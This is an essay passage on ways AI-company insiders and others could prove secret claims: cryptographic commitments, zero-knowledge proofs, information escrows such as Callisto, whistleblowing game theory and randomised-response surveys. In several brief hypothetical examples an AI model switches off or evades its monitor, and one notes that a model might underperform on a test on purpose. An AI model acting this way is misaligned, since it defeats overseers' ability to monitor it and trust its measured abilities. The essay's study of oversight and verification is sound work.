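Examiners' opinions on redactions would tell outsiders more if they were compulsory. Suppose companies heavily redact 100 reports, 80 to protect real secrets and 20 to hide something embarrassing. Examiners who must give an opinion object to 15 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. An objection then raises the chance that a report hides something embarrassing from 20% to 79%, and agreement lowers it to 6%. If examiners may stay silent and fear losing access, they might object to only 5 of the 20 and 1 of the 80. Their silence would then lower the chance only to 16%.

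Redactions could also expire. Many commercial secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a company could commit to releasing the removed passages after a year unless the examiner agreed that publishing them would still be dangerous. Outside scientists could then check METR's judgements against the evidence and decide how far to trust its next report.

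## Proving a secret finding without revealing it

An outside examiner can read a secret and vouch for it, but readers must then trust the examiner. Cryptographers have developed techniques that let the holder of a secret give outsiders something they can check for themselves. Some only let the holder show later what they had written by a certain date. Others can show today that a claim is true, provided it is precise enough for a calculation or a measurement to settle. Many insiders' warnings are not that precise.

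### Sealing a statement for later

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short code that the author of a secret text publishes in order to prove later what the text said when the code was published. People usually make one with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. For example, "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3.

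Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes "In test 14 on 3 March, the model switched off its monitor in 9 of 40 runs", adds 32 random characters and posts only the SHA-256 hash of the result. Two years later, the company releases its test records. The engineer then publishes the sentence and the random characters, and anyone can run them through SHA-256 and check that the output matches the posted hash. A match shows that the engineer almost certainly knew those figures when posting the hash.

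A commitment should be *hiding*, meaning that the code doesn't reveal the text. The random characters are there to ensure this. Without them, a rival who guessed the form of the sentence could try every combination of 100 test numbers, 365 dates and 41 possible results, about 1.5 million sentences, which a laptop can hash in seconds. CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025) describes the same weakness in an online game whose players commit to a move before revealing it. If the padding is predictable, an opponent can try all three moves. If each of the engineer's 32 characters can take 16 values, every sentence has 2¹²⁸ versions, far too many to try.

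A commitment should also be *binding*, meaning that its author cannot later produce a different text with the same code. This can fail if the hash function is weak. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, a programming exercise, explains how to publish a code before a baseball season and afterwards reveal a matching text that contains the real results. The forger prepares many starting points that all lead to the published code, then looks for filler that connects the results to one of them. Doing this with SHA-256 would take far more computing power than anyone has.

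Another trick takes less computation and works with any hash function. Suppose a fraud wants to appear to have predicted ten yes-or-no events. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the fraud posts a hash of each one, using different accounts, and later opens only the hash of the correct set. A reader who sees only that one will think the chance of guessing it was 1 in 1,024, although success was certain. A commitment is therefore much more convincing if its author lists all their commitments in one place and promises to open every one by a fixed date.

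Anthropic keeps a public ledger of this kind for software flaws. It lists a hash of each finding and adds details as the finding moves through disclosure, so readers can see which entries are still secret. But the listed dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or posted the hash. Anyone who wants independent evidence of the date needs an archived copy of the page.

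A commitment is almost neutral in Milgrom's sense until its author reveals the text behind it, because a hash of nonsense looks just like a hash of a grave secret. It is more useful for checking later whether a warning was right. Senator Wyden's CIA warning is too vague to check, but publishing a hash of one sentence naming the activity would have fixed what he meant. Secrecy rules would still cover that sentence, so he would have to wait for declassification before revealing it.

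### Senator Rockefeller's envelope

Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar record on paper. On 17 July 2003 he attended a briefing with Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret programme in which the NSA intercepted Americans' international communications without court orders, and he then wrote Cheney a letter by hand. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) reproduces most of it. Rockefeller wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he could not consult staff or lawyers. NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* quotes another line: "I am retaining a copy of this letter in a sealed envelope".

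The New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, and after President Bush acknowledged it, Rockefeller released the letter. NBC News reported that Rockefeller retrieved his copy from the committee's secure space, but according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*, Cheney later told CBS that Rockefeller "couldn't even find it" and had to ask Cheney's office for a copy. If Cheney was right, the envelope did not give Rockefeller the proof he needed, but the letter's authenticity is hard to doubt because Cheney, its recipient, had a copy on file.

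The letter proved that Rockefeller had doubts in July 2003. It did not describe the programme or call it illegal, so opening it confirmed no fact about the surveillance. It also did not settle what happened before he wrote it. Cheney maintained that nobody had objected in the meetings, although Rockefeller began the letter by saying he was writing to "reiterate" his concerns. Rockefeller's staff said in 2005 that he had first heard of the programme on the day he met Cheney, according to UPI (2005), whereas Adler and colleagues say that he had also had a briefing in January 2003. The public did not know about the envelope in 2003, so it could not have served as a warning.

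### Solving a challenge that someone else set

Someone who claims they can break a code can prove it by breaking one. Suppose a sceptic asks for the factors of 8,051. The answer, 83 × 97, takes a few seconds to check and doesn't reveal how anyone found it. The same is true of numbers hundreds of digits long, and in 1991 the company RSA Laboratories published a list of them for anyone to factor. The sceptic has to choose the number, because anyone can multiply two primes and pretend to have factored the result.

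To set a challenge for elliptic curves, a cryptographer could turn a public phrase into a public key by a fixed rule, so that nobody knows the matching private key. Anyone who then publishes that private key, or signs a message with it, has shown that they can break keys of that size.

The results in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) show which kinds of attack suit this approach. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on weakened versions of several ciphers. A cipher scrambles text in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds than the real one.

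| Target | Anthropic's attack | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version | About 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴ | Yes |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted texts | Yes, in under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Recovers the full key | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks | No |

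The cryptographer Matthew Green called the HAWK attack "extremely easy" to verify. It runs in a few hours against a challenge that HAWK's designers set, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. The AES attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of texts that the attacker has chosen, which would take about 1.3 million years to collect at a billion billion a second. Experts therefore have to check the argument on paper, and Green was not sure how large the speed-up would be once someone had worked out every detail. Claude took a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

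Sharing the code, as Green suggests for HAWK, would also reveal the method. To keep the method secret, the attacker has to run the attack on a key that the sceptic has chosen. Anthropic could have done this in July with its attack on LEA, when it had not yet published the full results. An outsider would pick a secret key and use it to encrypt the texts that Anthropic asked for, and Anthropic would reply with the key, which it would have practically no chance of guessing.

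This kind of demonstration is harder to arrange for an attack that is alarming but slow. The method imagined earlier, for example, would need 2⁸⁰ steps to break a 256-bit elliptic curve, which few organisations could carry out. But it would break a 160-bit curve in only 2⁵⁰ steps, which would take about 19 minutes on a thousand processors that each do a billion steps a second. The usual attack would take a billion times as long, so a quick answer would be strong evidence of a better method. It would also reveal that elliptic curves were the weak point, which Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to say in December.

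### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the two totals are equal.

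If the bags match, an honest Alice always passes, which cryptographers call *completeness*. If one bag holds 50 marbles and the other 60, Alice can pass only by rigging one pair of buckets to hide the difference and hoping that Bob leaves that pair until last. She succeeds one time in ten. If she repeats the procedure *n* times with fresh buckets, her chance of passing every time is (1/10)ⁿ, or one in a thousand after three rounds. This property is called *soundness*. Bob also learns almost nothing about what the bags hold, because a total of 7,431 could be 7,381 plus 50 or 7,371 plus 60. This is the *zero-knowledge* property, and it requires the random numbers to vary over a much wider range than the contents of the bags.

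Very few public warnings are as informative as such a proof. Three rounds have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, enough to raise the probability of a claim from 5% to 98%. But Bob learns only that the bags match, not whether the marbles are dangerous.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Future arms-control treaties may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning its design. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each object with a reference warhead by shining neutrons through both.

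An ordinary neutron image would reveal the design, so the owner first loads each detector with a negative of the image. Suppose one detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way and 500 with the reference warhead in place. The owner preloads it with a count of 700. A genuine warhead adds about 500, bringing the total to 1,200, the same as if there had been no object and no preload. A fake that let 600 through would bring the total to 1,300, which is 100 more than expected and nearly three times the usual random error.

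The owner could cheat by preparing a negative to suit a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which preloaded detectors to use on each object, including the reference. In a presentation, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, because a cheat's chance of passing halves with each round and is about 3% after five.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea on patterns of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a hood. Their detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles, which avoided electronics that either side could tamper with. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts were flat apart from random noise. The detectors clearly exposed three of the four altered patterns. The fourth, in which one aluminium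 cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker result that would arise by chance about once in 77 tries. The researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetition.

The experiment supports the physics, but it tested only simple objects at one angle and one neutron energy. The method also depends on a genuine reference warhead, which inspectors might take from a missile of their choice. If the reference is fake, identical fakes will pass every round. The warheads' owner also has to take part, so the method could not have helped Mordechai Vanunu prove what he knew about Dimona.

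### Google's hidden attack circuit

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a real, previously unpublished improvement to an attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, could take just minutes to break the elliptic curve that bitcoin uses. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed were almost 20 times as high. The researchers withheld the circuit, the list of operations the computer would carry out, to avoid helping attackers. But they worried that an estimate without evidence might look unscientific or spread needless fear.

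The proof shows only that Google has a circuit with a particular SHA-256 hash, that the circuit uses at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations, and that it correctly adds points on the curve for all 9,024 test inputs. A second proof covers a circuit with more qubits and fewer of these operations. Point addition is the most resource-intensive part of the attack, which repeats it 28 times.

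A fixed, random-looking rule derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not pick easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Occasional errors are acceptable because the attack still usually works. A public program ran the tests on the secret circuit, inside software that produces a proof that the program ran as written.

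The proof does not cover the step from one point addition to the whole attack, which relies on published methods, or the estimate of half a million qubits, which relies on assumptions about future hardware. It is also only as reliable as the program that checks the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm got Google's software to accept a proof for a circuit that appeared to use none of the difficult operations but actually used about six million. One bug let the circuit keep these operations from being counted, and another let it erase information, which real quantum circuits cannot do.

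Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. It had switched off some safety checks in the program, presumably because proving every step takes a lot of computing and the checks would have run millions of times. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it rather than in scientific experts. Still, outsiders could find the bugs because Google had published the checking program, whereas they can't check an examiner's private judgement for errors.

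In principle, Anthropic and OpenAI could use a similar proof for the weaknesses they announced in December. An independent group could create one RSA key and one elliptic-curve key and destroy the private halves. The companies could then prove that they had recovered at least one of the private keys without showing which. This would require an attack fast enough to run. Google's proof relies on elliptic curves, but this one should not, in case they are the weak method.

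### What a proof tells rivals

Google's secret lasted about two months. Craig Gidney had helped design the hidden circuits. On 1 June, in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he congratulated the French researcher André Schrottenloher on matching them. Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) gives a full design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but fewer of the resource-intensive operations.

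In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe a later public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved such a circuit. By 26 July the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million computationally demanding operations. The contest's task was somewhat easier than Google's, but a version adapted for the full attack needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million of these operations, still below Google's figures.

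Gidney thinks that announcements like Google's attract many more people to a problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. Suppose a group could gain $50 million from an attack, and a search would cost $5 million and succeed half the time if the attack existed. If the group thinks there is a 10% chance that it exists, the search is worth an expected $2.5 million, so the group won't search. A vague warning that raised its estimate to 15% would not change that decision, but a proof would, because the search would then be worth $25 million.

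The speed of the French result is not clear evidence for this, because Gidney says Google's earlier papers contained the main idea. Schrottenloher might have found the result without the proof, though he had Google's exact figures to aim for. Gidney now believes the benefits of such proofs are negligible and that researchers "should just publish openly". That seems right for a circuit that needs a machine nobody has built, but less obviously right for an attack that works on today's computers, where even two months would help defenders.

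### Proofs about AI models

An AI company could use the same methods to prove a test score. It would publish a hash of the model, let an outsider choose the questions, and prove that the model with that hash scored at least a certain amount. The time needed to compute the proofs is an obstacle. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a question, a test of 10,000 questions would take one machine 104 days. The methods may have become faster since, but the most advanced models are much larger than the one they used.

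Such a proof would not show that the hashed model was the one the company's staff used, or that the questions measured anything dangerous. A model might also do badly on purpose. Similarly, a proof could show that a file of test records lists 40 failures, but not that the file is genuine, unless someone trustworthy, such as an outside examiner working at the company, had signed it when the tests took place.

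An employee acting alone has fewer options, since the company holds the model. But many mail servers automatically add a digital signature to outgoing messages, so an employee could prove that they held a signed company email containing a certain sentence without showing the rest. The sentence might itself be confidential, though, and the company might work out who had received the email.

These techniques cannot prove Jacob Coxon's charge that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly, because no calculation defines "responsibly". An insider could make a narrower charge instead, such as that a company released a model before finishing the tests listed in its own policy. Signed records could settle whether that happened, but people would still have to judge whether the release was reckless.

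## Pooling reports from several insiders

An employee who can't prove a claim becomes easier to believe when a colleague separately reports the same thing. But somebody has to report first, and if every witness waits for another, nobody reports. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) gives two reasons why people willing to be the second accuser refuse to be the first. The accused can dismiss a lone accuser as a liar or a crank, and has only one person to punish. A lone witness may also be unsure that the conduct was wrong until others object to it too.

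### How an information escrow works

An *information escrow* is a third party that holds a report and releases it only when a set condition is met, such as a second matching report. Ayres and Unkovic designed one for sexual harassment at universities:

1. A student deposits an account that names the accused.
2. The escrow holder checks that the student is genuine, for example through a university email address, and keeps the account secret.
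3. If a second student names the same person, the holder compares the accounts. If both seem honest and similar enough, it forwards them to the authorities together.
4. Until then, the first student can turn the deposit into an ordinary complaint at any time, but can't withdraw it for a year or two.

The limit on withdrawals discourages people from making a deposit just to find out whether someone else has accused the same person. Depositors don't know whether they are first, and they can't copy an earlier account. Two accounts that agree on unusual details are therefore stronger evidence than two public accusations, unless the accusers colluded. Ayres and Unkovic concede that collusion may be harder to detect in an escrow. The holder can look for signs that the accusers never met, such as having attended the university in different years.

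An escrow can also keep reports from reaching an investigator. In a simulation in which 10% of victims would complain openly, Ayres and Unkovic found that adding an escrow raised a harasser's chance of facing an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. Nearly 75% of deposits were never matched, and that share rose to 97% when release required three reports instead of two. When 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, because some of them made a deposit instead. The inputs were guesses, partly from an informal poll of professors and students, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

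The same trade-off applies to the earlier example, where the problem has a 5% base rate and each of the twenty insiders has a 5% chance of speaking if it is real and a 1% chance if it is not.

| What outsiders hear | How often they hear it if the problem is real | Chance that the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| At least one public warning | 64% | 16% |
| An escrow match, at the same reporting rates | 26% | 45% |
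| An escrow match, if safety triples both rates | 82% | 27% |
| The same, but a false rumour produces a match in a tenth of harmless cases | 82% | 17% |

An escrow that made insiders no more willing to report would be more accurate than public warnings but would miss most real problems. If it tripled the reporting rates, it would be more accurate than public warnings and would also catch more real problems. The last row shows that shared rumours could remove most of the gain in accuracy.

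### What happened at Callisto

In 2015, the American non-profit Callisto began offering an escrow for reports of sexual assault on university campuses. Students could save a time-stamped record, send it to their university, or have it sent only if another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report* (2018), 10,506 people had visited the service, or 9.1% of the undergraduates with access. Students entered about 30% of completed records for matching, and 10% of the records entered since 2015 had matched. Callisto also reported that survivors who visited its site were six times as likely to report an assault as those who did not. But survivors already thinking of reporting were probably more likely to visit, so the comparison doesn't show that the site caused the difference.

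Callisto's customers were universities, which a match could embarrass. Its current chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, told Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence* that she believes universities did not want to identify repeat offenders because it would lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. The University of Wisconsin turned down a fully funded installation, according to The Badger Herald's *UW denies implementation of Callisto sexual assault reporting services, students demand answers* (2019). Stanford adopted the service, but only 9% of its students knew about it. The Stanford Daily's *Callisto Campus, tool for documenting sexual assault at colleges, discontinued* (2020) reported that Callisto was closing the campus version and had planned to delete the stored records, although it kept no list of users to notify. Callisto dropped the plan to delete the records after complaints.

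The replacement, Callisto Vault, opened nationally in October 2023 to anyone with an American university email address. Universities play no part in it. A survivor enters the state where the assault happened and an identifier for the assailant, such as a phone number or social media account. If two entries match, a counsellor contacts each survivor separately, and the survivors decide what to do.

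Callisto can't read an entry until another entry names the same person. In the design described in *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018), software turns each entry into a point on a secret straight line that depends on the person named. Any number of lines pass through one point, so a single entry doesn't reveal the line. A second entry naming the same person provides another point, and the two points determine the line, which supplies the key that unlocks the entries.

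Using phone numbers and account names avoids confusing two people who share a name, but it doesn't prevent every false match. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that assailants often enter their own identifiers, presumably to find out whether anyone has named them. A counsellor therefore checks each match before telling the survivors. An employer could do the same by having a loyal manager deposit an invented concern and wait for a match.

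It is hard to say how often the new system finds a match. Callisto says that 15% of entries in a two-year pilot matched, while Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto* gives a figure of about one in 40 survivors. The first figure counts entries and the second counts people, but the gap is large enough that they probably also cover different periods.

Callisto almost closed in September 2024 when it ran out of money. It stopped accepting new accounts and warned that dissolving would mean deleting the data (Callisto, 2024). Donors rescued it. A deposit may wait years for a match, so an escrow needs funding that lasts at least as long.

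### Whether it would work for company secrets

Two students who name the same assailant usually describe separate assaults, so the second report is new evidence. But when two engineers report the same failed test, their agreement helps confirm that the test failed and adds little about how dangerous the failure was. An escrow could match reports by model name and test date, but it would struggle with a concern like Daniel Kokotajlo's about OpenAI's general direction, which different people would describe differently. If only one person saw a result, their report would never match, so the escrow must also let them go ahead alone.

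The escrow holder could face legal claims from the people it helps to accuse. Ayres and Unkovic think American law would probably protect it from a defamation suit, because it only passes on other people's statements. Company secrets are a harder problem, because the deposit itself may break a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give a trade secret to a lawyer or an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected breach of law. A lawyer would therefore be a safer escrow holder than a charity, but the Act wouldn't cover reports about many of the dangers that worry AI researchers, because those dangers break no law. A company might also ask a court to make the holder hand over its deposits. Encryption like Callisto's would help, because the holder could not read unmatched deposits.

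### Why a regulator should not simply act on every report

Even a confidential report can expose its author once somebody acts on it. If inspectors arrive a week after a disputed test that three people saw, managers will suspect those three. Chassang and Padró i Miquel modeled this problem in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), published in final form in 2019 as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, an agent may misbehave, a monitor knows whether the agent has done so, and a principal decides whether to intervene. The monitor sends the principal a message that nobody can verify, and the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

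In a simplified version with invented numbers, the agent is a company, the monitor an employee and the principal a regulator. An inspection costs a misbehaving company 10. Punishing the employee harshly enough to deter reports costs the company another 10, in lawsuits and lost staff. The company sees inspections but not reports, so it must punish the employee after any inspection to make its threat credible.

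If the regulator inspects after every report and at no other time, the company's threat keeps the employee silent, so no inspection happens and the company never has to carry out the threat. But if the regulator inspects 60% of the time after a report and 40% of the time without one, a company that makes the threat still faces an inspection 40% of the time. It must then also punish the employee, for an average loss of 40% × 20 = 8. A company that makes no threat can expect a report, and loses 60% × 10 = 6 on average. The company does better not to threaten, so the employee can report safely.

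| Chance of inspection after a report / without one | Company's cost with a threat | Company's cost without a threat | What happens | How often a misbehaving company faces inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 10 | Employee stays silent | 0% |
| 80% / 20% | 4 | 8 | Employee stays silent | 20% |
| 30% / 20% | 4 | 3 | Employee reports | 30% |
| 60% / 40% | 8 | 6 | Employee reports | 60% |

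Under these assumptions, the threat is worthwhile only if a report more than doubles the chance of an inspection. A regulator who responds to 30% of reports can therefore catch more misconduct than one who responds to 80%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise principals to "first get monitors to complain, then scale up enforcement", without making interventions more revealing. In the table, this is the move from the third row to the fourth, where both chances double.

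To provide this protection, the regulator in the last row ignores 40% of reports and inspects 40% of the companies that nobody has complained about. Ignoring a report of a grave danger because of a random draw would be very hard to defend. The regulator could instead follow up every report and inspect 70% of the other companies, which would also make the threat unprofitable but would take a lot of inspectors. Examiners who already work inside a company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, might provide similar protection with less effort, because they have many other reasons to ask about a particular test.

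Heavy penalties can also undermine pooled reports. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) found that when the punishment is large compared with what the offender gains, potential accusers have a strong motive to coordinate. Each report then depends less on what the accuser knows and more on what the others will do, and the reports can become almost uninformative. One of the paper's remedies is a lighter punishment, which is a reason for an escrow match to lead to an inspection before any large fine.

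### Asking everyone with a coin toss

Researchers can survey the whole staff, whereas an escrow depends on volunteers. But employees may not answer honestly if they fear their employer will see the answers. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, in which the answer depends partly on a chance device that only the respondent can see. A simple later version uses a coin.

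Suppose researchers ask 200 employees, "Have you seen a serious safety problem that your company has not disclosed?" Each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes whatever the truth is. If 130 people say yes, about 100 of them did so because of the coin. The other 30 came from the roughly 100 who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. In general:

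true share = 2 × (share who said yes) − 1

An employer who saw the individual answers could not tell which employees had seen a problem. Only about 46% of those who said yes would have seen one, compared with 30% of all staff.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. If the 200 are a random sample from a much larger staff, the standard error is 2 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 6.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true share is probably between 17% and 43%. With 200 honest answers to the direct question, the margin would have been about 6 points, and 46 such answers would have been as precise as the 200 noisy ones. If the 200 are the company's entire staff, the coins are the only source of uncertainty, and the margin is about 12 points.

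The method also relies on people following the rules. Some employees will be reluctant to say yes when it isn't true, or may not trust that the coin protects them. If a tenth of those who got tails said no, the total would fall to 120 and the estimate to 20%.

### Surveys of AI researchers and company staff

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The share was about the same in industry as in universities, and a larger group worried about controlling future AI. This doesn't contradict Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, because someone who agreed with it could still worry most about a more likely harm. "Industry"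 also includes many companies that don't build the most advanced models.

AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has developed a more relevant survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops them from raising concerns and how their companies handle those concerns, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI uses trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata but says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which could put off the most cautious employees. Those who respond to a whistleblower group may be more worried than their colleagues.

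Companies may resist such questions. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI said that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked staff about internal whistleblower channels. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews in which many insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. The interviews suggest why people keep quiet, but they can't show how common these problems are among staff.

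### What a percentage would add

A good survey could show whether the two dozen unnamed sources of November 2026 spoke for a small minority or for most of their colleagues. It could also test Samuel Marks's statement that senior staff are more concerned. But it would need a high response rate. If 200 people at a company of 2,000 respond and 60% are alarmed, the share of the whole staff who are alarmed could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on how many of those who didn't respond are alarmed.

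Even if everyone responded, the percentage would measure how common a belief is, not whether it is true. Colleagues read the same internal reports and influence one another, and people who think AI is unimportant rarely apply to the leading AI companies. So the insiders may all be wrong in the same direction, and a margin of error does not account for that. Reassuring results have the same weakness. The nuclear reviewers the GAO surveyed nearly all agreed about plant designs, but they had worked under the same rules and managers.

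A change over time can be more informative than a single figure. If the share of employees who were alarmed jumped from 20% to 50% in the month after a company finished training a new model, its long-standing culture would be a poor explanation, though one frightening memo might explain the jump. Researchers can also ask what employees have seen for themselves. Reports from sixty people who watched a model evade its monitors are stronger evidence than reports from sixty who only heard about it, although all sixty may have watched the same test.
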